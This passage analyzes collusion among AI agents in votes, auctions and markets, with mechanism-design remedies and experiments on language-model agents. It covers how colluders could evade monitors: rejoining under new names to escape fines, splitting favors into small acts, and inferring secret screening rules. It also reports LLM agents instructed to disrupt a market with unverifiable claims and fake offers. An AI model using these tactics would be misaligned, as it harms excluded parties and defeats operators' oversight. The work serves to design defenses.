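An agent that uses several names doesn't need a partner to collude. Makoto Yokoo and co-authors studied this problem in auctions and called it false-name bidding. Suppose an auctioneer sells two items. The pair is worth 50 to A and 60 to C, but neither item is worth anything to them separately. Under the standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the items go to whoever bids the most in total, and each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. If everyone bids honestly, C wins and pays 50.

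Now suppose A enters under two names and bids 50 for a different item under each. The two bids total 100, more than C's 60 for the pair, so A wins both items. Each name pays 10, the difference between the 60 the other bidders could get without it and the 50 they get with it. A therefore pays 20 for a pair it values at 50, and C gets nothing. Yokoo and co-authors proved that no rule for auctions of this kind can both remove every gain from false names and always give the items to whoever values them most.

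In the three-agent vote, B could enter under three names and win by three votes to two without paying A. The record would contain three names that always vote together, but three honest companies with similar interests would look the same.

B gains 40 from Y, so an entry fee of more than 20 for each of the two extra names would deter it. But an honest B earns only 20 when X wins, so the fee would take all of it. The operator could instead check which company owns each agent and allow each company one vote, but this would add work for the operator and the agents would lose their anonymity.

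A new name also lets an agent escape a fine. Suppose the operator bills A and B 66.7 each after a conviction, and a new name costs 10. If both abandon their old names and rejoin under new ones, they pay a total of 20 instead of 133.3. With the detector assumed earlier, the expected penalty for the deal falls from 30 to 4.5, far below their joint gain.

An entry deposit of 66.7 per name prevents this, because the operator already holds the money when it convicts A. The operator must keep the deposit until the period for investigating A's votes ends, or A could withdraw it right after the session. If tying up money costs an agent 0.1% of the deposit per session, an honest agent would lose 2 over 30 sessions. A deposit doesn't stop B from voting three times, because B gets all three deposits back if nobody catches B.

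Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 article on cheap pseudonyms examines what happens when anyone can change names for free. The other participants then have to distrust newcomers, because any of them could be a known cheat under a new name. The operator could act on this distrust by halving a new agent's earnings for its first four sessions. A would then lose 80 by rejoining, more than the fine it would escape. But every honest newcomer would also lose 80 and, unlike with a deposit, never get it back. Friedman and Resnick consider entry fees and names that each person can obtain only once. Such names require somebody to check that people don't register twice.

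### Many small gains

Suppose A and B spread their gain of 30 over five minor sessions, at 6 each. The operator audits such sessions at a rate of 10% and still fines the pair 133.3 each time it catches them. If the detector works as well as before, their expected penalty above that of an honest pair is

5 × 0.10 × 0.45 × 133.3 = 30,

the same as for one large deal. Splitting the gain therefore achieves nothing as long as the detector stays just as accurate. However, a small favor is easier to mistake for ordinary behavior. If the detector flags only 15% of these acts and still flags 5% of honest pairs, the expected penalty falls to 6.7, and the deal pays.

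The monitor can respond by judging a pair's conduct over many sessions, since small favors that look harmless separately may form a pattern. This requires keeping confidential records for longer, and it can cast suspicion on honest pairs that often work together, because their innocent agreements also accumulate.

### Adapting to a known screen

Once A and B know what a monitor looks for, they can try to avoid detection. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a badly chosen screen can even make collusion easier.

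In a simplified version of their example, two firms repeatedly bid for a contract that costs them nothing to carry out, and the buyer will pay at most 100. If both bid 100, each wins half the time and earns 50 on average. Either firm could win for certain and earn almost 100 by bidding slightly less. If the firms care little enough about the future, they undercut each other until the price reaches zero.

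Now suppose a regulator investigates both firms whenever the winning bid suddenly changes. If one firm undercuts the other, it starts a price war, the price collapses, and both face a heavy penalty. Neither dares to undercut, so the price stays high. A monitor that flagged every sudden change in voting could likewise help A and B keep their deal. If they had always voted together, either one breaking the deal would draw attention to both.

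Ortner and colleagues recommend safe tests, which a firm that competes honestly passes almost every time once there is enough data, whatever the other firms do. A cartel can't use such a test to threaten a member that wants to leave, because the member can pass by competing honestly. Ortner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, safe tests don't make new forms of collusion possible in any significant way. Cartels that survive learn to pass, but passing may force them to bid lower, and in one example from the paper, having to pass makes collusion unprofitable.

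Construction auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura suggest that cartels adapt to avoid detection. Regulators often look for bids that are suspiciously close together. Earlier research had found signs of collusion in Tsuchiura, but about 400 auctions there from 2007 to 2009 had almost no close bids, which may mean that the firms avoided them. Another possible explanation is that an intermediary helped the cartel coordinate its bids.

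The missing bids are also suspicious, because a firm that never wins narrowly could have bid slightly more and still won, and an honest firm would have done so. Ortner and colleagues use this to build a second safe test, which the adapted bids would fail.

A safe test for votes is hard to design because honest agents can vote almost any way. One possible test is to look for contradictions in an agent's signed offers. Suppose agent A openly offers to vote for X in return for 15, then refuses 20 from C and votes for Y. This is much stranger than an ordinary change of mind, but new information about Y could still explain it.

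The operator could instead keep its screening rules secret. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may work them out from repeated penalties, especially if they can read their own logs. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest agents to avoid false alarms. Idowu and colleagues also recommend random audits, which are harder to plan around but take more work because they include sessions that look normal.

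### When evasion is costly

A designer might reply that forcing agents to evade detection is a partial success, because evasion makes side deals more expensive and less reliable. Suppose A and B expect to gain 30 from a side deal, the fine is 133.3, and precautions reduce their chance of punishment from 25% to 10%. Their expected penalty, above that of an honest pair, falls from 30 to 10, so they will make the deal if the precautions cost less than 20. If misunderstandings also cause the deal to fall through half the time, their expected gain drops to 15. With the expected penalty still at 10, they can afford to spend only about 5 on precautions.

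Keppo and colleagues found that two sellers had much more trouble keeping prices high when one couldn't see the other's prices, which supports the designer's reply. The Ticino cartel is a strong counterexample, because it avoided payments between its members, yet Imhof and colleagues estimate that it raised prices by at least 45%. The cartel shared out contracts by cost, which made its bids look competitive and also increased its profits.

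The precautions can also add to the harm. If A and B spend 10 on them and Y wins, the group loses 40 instead of 30, and C is no better off. Suppose every session offers this opportunity, and A and B would always take it if nobody monitored them. If auditing costs 2 per session, the monitor has to prevent 30% of the deals for the group to break even. If it prevents half of them, the average loss falls from 30 to 22 per session, so the designer's reply holds. If it prevents only a fifth, the loss rises to 34, and the group would do better without the monitor.

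## Negotiation rules that remove the gain from side deals

A monitor that agents can evade may do the group more harm than good. The designer of a negotiation can instead look for collusion-proof rules, under which agents gain nothing from a side deal. These rules work without detection or fines, but most require the agents to make payments, and some require the designer to have information about the agents that is hard to get.

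### Testing the three-agent vote

Economists define resistance to coalitions in several ways. Under each definition, a coalition gains if at least one member ends up better off and none ends up worse off.

- A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can gain by misreporting its members' preferences, whatever the other agents report.
- A set of choices is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can gain by changing its members' choices together while everyone else's choices stay the same.
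- A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only agreements that are self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition would gain by breaking them.

Majority voting between two options meets all three standards if agents can't pay each other. The result can only change from X to Y if at least one agent that prefers X votes for Y, which would leave that agent worse off. In the three-agent vote, A would lose 10.

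Once B can pay A 25, both gain 15 from the deal, so honest voting is no longer a strong equilibrium. Honest voting may still be coalition-proof, depending on who enforces the deal. In a single vote without enforcement, whichever of them acts last gains by breaking the deal.

| Can B pay A? | Is honest voting a strong equilibrium? | Is it coalition-proof? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, but nobody enforces the deal | No | Yes |
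| Yes, and a third party enforces the deal | No | No |

The protection in the second row is weak because agents that expect to meet again can often enforce a deal themselves. A cautious designer therefore looks for rules that work even when A and B can rely on each other's promises.

Rules that stop individual agents from lying may not stop pairs from lying together. Suppose each agent reports how much more it values one option than the other. The option with the higher total wins, and each agent pays for any loss its report causes the others, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. If everyone is honest, option X beats option Y by 70 to 40, with agent C contributing 60 of X's total. Without C, Y would have won by 40 to 10, so C pays the difference of 30.

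No agent can gain by lying alone. But if A and B each claim to value Y at 100 more than X, Y wins by 200 to 60. Neither of them pays anything, because Y would still have won by 100 to 60 with only one of their reports. Their joint gain is 30, the same as in the ordinary vote.

### Designing against the best side contract

Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, analyzed how to design rules for agents that can communicate and collude even though each has private information. Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, applies their method to a firm with two divisions. The analysis proceeds in these steps:

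1. Each agent learns its own private information, such as its costs.
2. The designer offers a set of rules, and each agent accepts or refuses.
3. An imagined third party offers the agents a side contract, which specifies what they will tell the designer and what they will pay each other.
4. If both agents accept, they report their information to the third party, make the payments, and send the designer the reports that the contract prescribes. If either refuses, they act separately.
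5. The designer's rules determine the outcome.

The third party stands in for any secret bargaining between the agents. It tries to maximize their total payoff, but it doesn't know their private information and has no money of its own. The method assumes the agents keep to the side contract, although no court would enforce it. Jeon explains that this gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve.

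In ordinary rule design, each agent must do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. To this the designer adds coalition constraints, which require that no side contract the agents could carry out gives them a higher total payoff than being honest.

According to the collusion-proofness principle, the designer can limit the search to rules under which agents gain nothing from side deals, without missing a better result. If agents would make a side deal under some set of rules, the designer can write the result of that deal into the rules, so the agents no longer need to arrange it themselves.

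Rules that remove the gain from side deals can still be bad for some agents. In the three-agent vote, the designer could make it a rule that Y wins and B pays A 25. A and B would then have no reason to make a side deal, but C would still lose 60. The principle makes it easier to find the best achievable rules, but even those may produce a worse result than the designer could achieve if agents never colluded.

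#### Why private information gets in the way

Suppose A loses either 10 or 35 by switching to Y, and B gains either 15 or 40. Each figure is equally likely, and each agent knows only its own.

| | B gains 15 | B gains 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A loses 10 | Joint gain of 5 | Joint gain of 30 |
| A loses 35 | No worthwhile deal | Joint gain of 5 |

If A and B made every worthwhile deal, their combined gain would average 10. But the third party can arrange this only if A and B tell it the truth. When a deal would cause A to lose 10, A could claim the loss is 35. It would still get a deal half the time and receive 25 more than it needs, so it will tell the truth only if it expects to gain at least 12.5 by doing so. When B would gain 40, it could claim to gain only 15, so it also needs to expect at least 12.5 from telling the truth. Each of these cases occurs half the time, so A and B must gain an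 average of at least 6.25 each. That totals 12.5, which is more than the 10 that the deals produce.

Therefore, no side contract can secure every worthwhile deal. A and B could still agree on a fixed price of 12 and make a deal whenever A loses only 10, which gives them an average joint gain of 8.75. Private information here reduces the gain from collusion but doesn't remove it.

A designer can sometimes choose rules that make it more expensive for a coalition's members to be honest with each other. In Jeon's model of a firm, each unit of output needs a part from both divisions, and each division's costs are either low or high. If the two divisions' costs are strongly correlated, the owner's best plan is to produce least when one division reports low costs and the other high. In that position, the divisions would gain if both claimed high costs, because output would rise and the low-cost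 division would earn a profit on more units.

However, the extra output also gives a low-cost division more reason to lie to the third party. To keep that division honest, the side contract would have to pay it more than the collusion brings in, so the divisions fail to agree. The owner then does as well as if the divisions couldn't collude.

#### What the designer gives up

Private information causes inefficiency even without collusion. In Jeon's model, the owner produces less than the efficient amount when a division reports high costs, because this reduces what low-cost divisions can gain by overstating their costs.

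Whether collusion adds to this loss depends on whether the agents' information is correlated. Martimort and Laffont found no extra loss for two agents whose private information was uncorrelated. In a follow-up paper in 2000, they found that preventing collusion does add to the loss when the information is correlated. A designer can check honest agents' reports against each other, but colluding agents can make their reports match.

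Jeon finds no extra loss even with correlated information, because his agents can walk away from any result that would cost them money. This limits the penalties for mismatched reports so much that the owner can't reach the ideal outcome anyway.

### When preventing collusion costs nothing

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) shows that collusion does not reduce the designer's payoff in a much wider range of cases. The designer sets the rules so that it receives the same payoff whatever the agents do, and the agents share the rest. Che and Kim call this "selling the firm to the coalition."

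In one example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a standard auction, the lower bidder does the job and receives the other supplier's bid, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

Under Che and Kim's rule, the buyer always pays 2/3 to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid to do the job. If the suppliers' costs are 0.3 and 0.6, their equilibrium bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier does the job for 0.6 and earns 0.3, while the other keeps about 0.07. Together they earn 2/3 minus the cost of 0.3. No side deal can raise this total, because the buyer's payment is fixed and the cheaper supplier already does the work.

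The method also works when a different plan would earn the agents more in total than the designer's. To change the outcome, the agents would first have to pay one another to tell the truth, and the designer's fixed share leaves them too little money to do so. The designer doesn't need to know who organizes the collusion or how the members divide the proceeds.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Agents must be risk neutral, caring only about their average payoff, and they must be able to absorb losses. If the suppliers' costs are 0.8 and 0.9, the 2/3 the buyer pays doesn't cover even the lower cost, and together the suppliers lose at least 0.13. Agents must also decide whether to take part before they can collude. Otherwise, two expensive suppliers could compare costs and both stay out. If the agents' information is correlated, the method needs at least three agents.

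The three-agent vote is harder because only some of the agents collude, at another agent's expense. Che and Kim's method extends to this case if the designer can identify at least two of the possible colluders. The designer must also be able to protect the outsiders with rules under which honesty is always best and taking part never leaves them worse off, whatever information the other agents have.

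In a simplified version, the designer suspects A and B and makes them compensate C if Y wins. Their joint gain of 30 doesn't cover C's loss of 60, so the side deal would leave them worse off. In the earlier variant where X is worth only 20 to C and Y is better for the group, A and B could pay C the 20 and still gain 10, so Y would win.

But C has a reason to exaggerate. If it claimed to lose 40 instead of 20, A and B would give up on Y even though Y is better for the group. Someone has to know C's true loss, or the designer needs a more complicated rule that gives C no reason to lie.

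### Checking reports against a published count

A designer who can't verify each agent's report may be able to verify a total. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) studies a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know how much they value quality. Before anyone reports, an independent source such as a registry publishes a number based on how many traders there are of each type. The market then recalculates this number from the reports and cancels all trade if the two results differ.

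The published number can reveal very little. Suppose three sellers have low-quality goods, three have medium and three have high, and all the buyers are alike. The registry adds the number of medium sellers to twice the number of high sellers and publishes the remainder after dividing by three. The sum is 3 + 6 = 9, so the remainder is 0. Any false report by a single seller changes the remainder, and three possible announcements are enough however many sellers there are. In general, the minimum number of possible announcements needed is the number of seller qualities or the number of buyer types, whichever is larger.

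Two sellers can defeat this check if their lies cancel out. Vaccari therefore defines a stronger property, r-separation, which a published number has if it changes whenever up to r agents alter the counts by misreporting. The registry can protect against coalitions of two by dividing the number of medium sellers and the number of high sellers each by three and publishing both remainders.

| False reports | Reported medium and high sellers | Single remainder (truth: 0) | Two remainders (truth: 0 and 0) |
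|---|---|---|---|
| One low seller claims high | 3 and 4 | 2, trade cancelled | 0 and 1, trade cancelled |
| One low and one medium seller claim high | 2 and 5 | 0, not detected | 2 and 2, trade cancelled |
| Three low sellers claim high | 3 and 6 | 0, not detected | 0 and 0, not detected |
| One low and one high seller swap reports | 3 and 3 | 0, not detected | 0 and 0, not detected |

The two remainders allow nine possible announcements, compared with 55 if the registry published the full counts for nine sellers. When the check fails, everyone gets zero. Honest traders never get less than that, so a coalition of two can't gain from lies that change the counts.

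Even the full counts would not reveal the swap in the last row. Whether a swap is profitable depends on the prices and on who trades with whom. If the two sellers can pay each other, a swap is profitable whenever it raises their combined earnings.

Cancelling all trade is also harsh, because one mistaken report stops every honest trader from trading. An agent that wouldn't have traded anyway could shut down the market with a false report and lose nothing. Vaccari proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium but not the only one. The market can also remain without trade when the reports are wrong and no single agent can correct them.

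A similar check could in principle stop the side deal between A and B. If an independent source certified beforehand that two of the three agents prefer X, A's vote for Y would reduce the count to one and the mediator would void the vote. But Vaccari shows that the certified number must come from a source other than the reports it checks. A registry can count goods or licenses, but it has no record of what A prefers. The check would also void the vote if B had honestly persuaded A to switch to Y.

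### Using suspicion to set the terms

*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) combines collusion-resistant rules with a classifier that predicts which bidders are colluding. The auctioneer uses the prediction to set the terms of sale instead of imposing a fine.

Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical licenses to the two highest bidders, who each pay the third-highest bid. Three honest bidders value a license at 70, 50 and 30, and two colluders value one at 60 and 55. If everyone bids honestly, the price is 55. If the colluder with the 55 valuation bids nothing, the price falls to 50.

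Kudva and colleagues calculate the price only from the lower bids of the predicted honest bidders. Suppose this gives a price of 50. The auctioneer first offers the predicted honest bidders the licenses at that price, and the one who values a license at 70 buys. The auctioneer then offers the remaining license to the predicted colluders at the same price. Their bids affect neither the price nor the number of licenses left for them, so they gain nothing by lying.

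If the classifier is perfect, honesty is the best strategy for every bidder. If it makes mistakes, honesty is still the best strategy for honest bidders, but colluders it misses can influence the price. Kudva and colleagues conclude from their bounds on bidders' welfare that missing a colluder does less damage than labeling an honest bidder as a colluder.

A classifier that isn't accurate enough to justify fines could still be useful, because a wrongly suspected bidder loses its place in the queue but pays the same price as everyone else. The idea is harder to apply to the three-agent vote, which has no price to protect from A and B. The mediator could give suspected colluders less say, but that would seriously penalize any agent that was wrongly suspected.

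### Binding payments inside the protocol

The designer can also allow payments for votes as long as the mediator records them and everyone can make a counteroffer. As the first section showed, this open bidding keeps X in place in the three-agent vote. But binding payments don't always lead to the best total result. *CoopEval* cites a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players who can each make binding promises on their own still fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

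In this version of the dilemma, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A and B have made promises that lead both to cooperate. Their payoffs total 4, so at least one of them, say A, gets 2 or less. A can do better by promising instead to return anything that B's promise pays it, and to pay B slightly more than 1 if B cooperates while A defects. A then defects, and B cooperates because that leaves it slightly above 0 instead of at 0. A gets almost 3, and the total falls from 4 to 3. Any pair of promises that leads to cooperation is therefore unstable, because at least one agent would gain by changing its promise.

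Later researchers have studied contracts that take effect only after the players accept them. A mediator could apply this rule by making a recorded payment binding only if every party agrees. C could then veto B's payment to A unless C was compensated. But C could also demand more than its loss and block a payment that would raise the total. *CoopEval* notes that some contract rules rule out outcomes with a lower total but divide the gains unequally.

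### Mediators that act for the agents

Besides recording the agents' choices, the mediator could make choices for any agents that want it to. It would announce in advance what it will do for each group of agents that might delegate to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this arrangement in 2009. In what they call a strong mediated equilibrium, no coalition can gain by changing its members' choices, including whether to delegate.

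In the prisoner's dilemma above, the mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If only A withdraws, the mediator defects for B and A gets at most 0. A and B can't gain by withdrawing together either, because no outcome gives them a total above 4. This works without monitoring or fines because the mediator's announced response removes the reason to defect.

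Delegating votes to a mediator doesn't prevent the side deal in the three-agent vote. Suppose the mediator promises to vote for X if all three agents delegate. A and B can withdraw, vote for Y and share their gain of 30. The mediator still controls C's vote, but one vote can't stop a majority. Delegation protects an agent left out of a side deal only if the remaining delegators can make the deal unprofitable, for example because Y also needs C's money or consent.

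The service could even help A and B, because a private mediator could enforce their side deal by casting both their votes for Y and transferring the 25. *CoopEval* warns that agents can cooperate in ways that harm others. An operator could refuse votes from unofficial mediators, but A could get around this by giving the mediator its signing key.

### How language-model agents used mediators

*CoopEval* tested whether agents would design and use such mediators themselves. Six language models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although everyone would do better if all cooperated. Each agent proposed a mediator, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The agents followed the same procedure for contracts with binding payments.

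A score of 0 means the agents did no better than if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replaced lower-earning ones.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after less successful models are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history | 0.321 | Not calculated |
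| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract with binding payments | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Most of the proposed mediators were sound. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, but the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In most cases, at least one proposal had every participant's approval.

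Getting agents to delegate was harder. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand over their move even when a good mediator was available. They scored 0.243 and 0.583 with a mediator, while the other four models scored between 0.760 and 0.868. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable." In the simulation, mediators did as well as contracts once such models had largely disappeared, but an operator that lets each company bring its own agent can't count on that.

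Delegation also did well in a more complicated setting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to trade. When two agents agreed on an exchange, either could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers ran the market for 200 rounds and added programs that always cheated, starting with four in round 51 and reaching 16 by round 151.

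They compared eight arrangements by the total that an average honest agent earned.

| Arrangement | Total earned per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can choose new trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
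| Complaints to a judge, with a filing fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

The agents proposed and voted on the mediator's rules at the start, then decided trade by trade whether to use it. If both sides delegated to it, neither could cheat. The mediator charged nothing, and the agents used it for 57.8% of trades. None of the direct trades ended in cheating, which Ng and Shen attribute to the mediator being available as an alternative.

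Contracts did much worse than they did in *CoopEval*. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 with the mediator and 12,563 with communication alone. They rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts, let 725 expire, and broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. Delegating to the mediator took one step, whereas a contract had to be proposed, reviewed, signed and carried out. The penalty for breach was also only 6, twice the value of one traded unit, which may have been too small to deter cheating on large trades.

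Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents and tried six versions of the instructions telling these agents to disrupt the market. The most damaging version cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, to 1,350. In that version, the attackers sent private messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with attractive offers they never meant to honor. Honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less in rounds 51 to 100, but the market didn't collapse.

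These comparisons are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14.0%, slightly more than the best version lowered them. Ng and Shen think the first attackers accidentally helped by giving honest agents more partners to trade with, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain much of the difference.

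The mediator in this market prevented two trading partners, who both wanted the exchange to go through, from cheating each other. B's payment to A is also an exchange that both sides want, but it harms C, who has no part in it.
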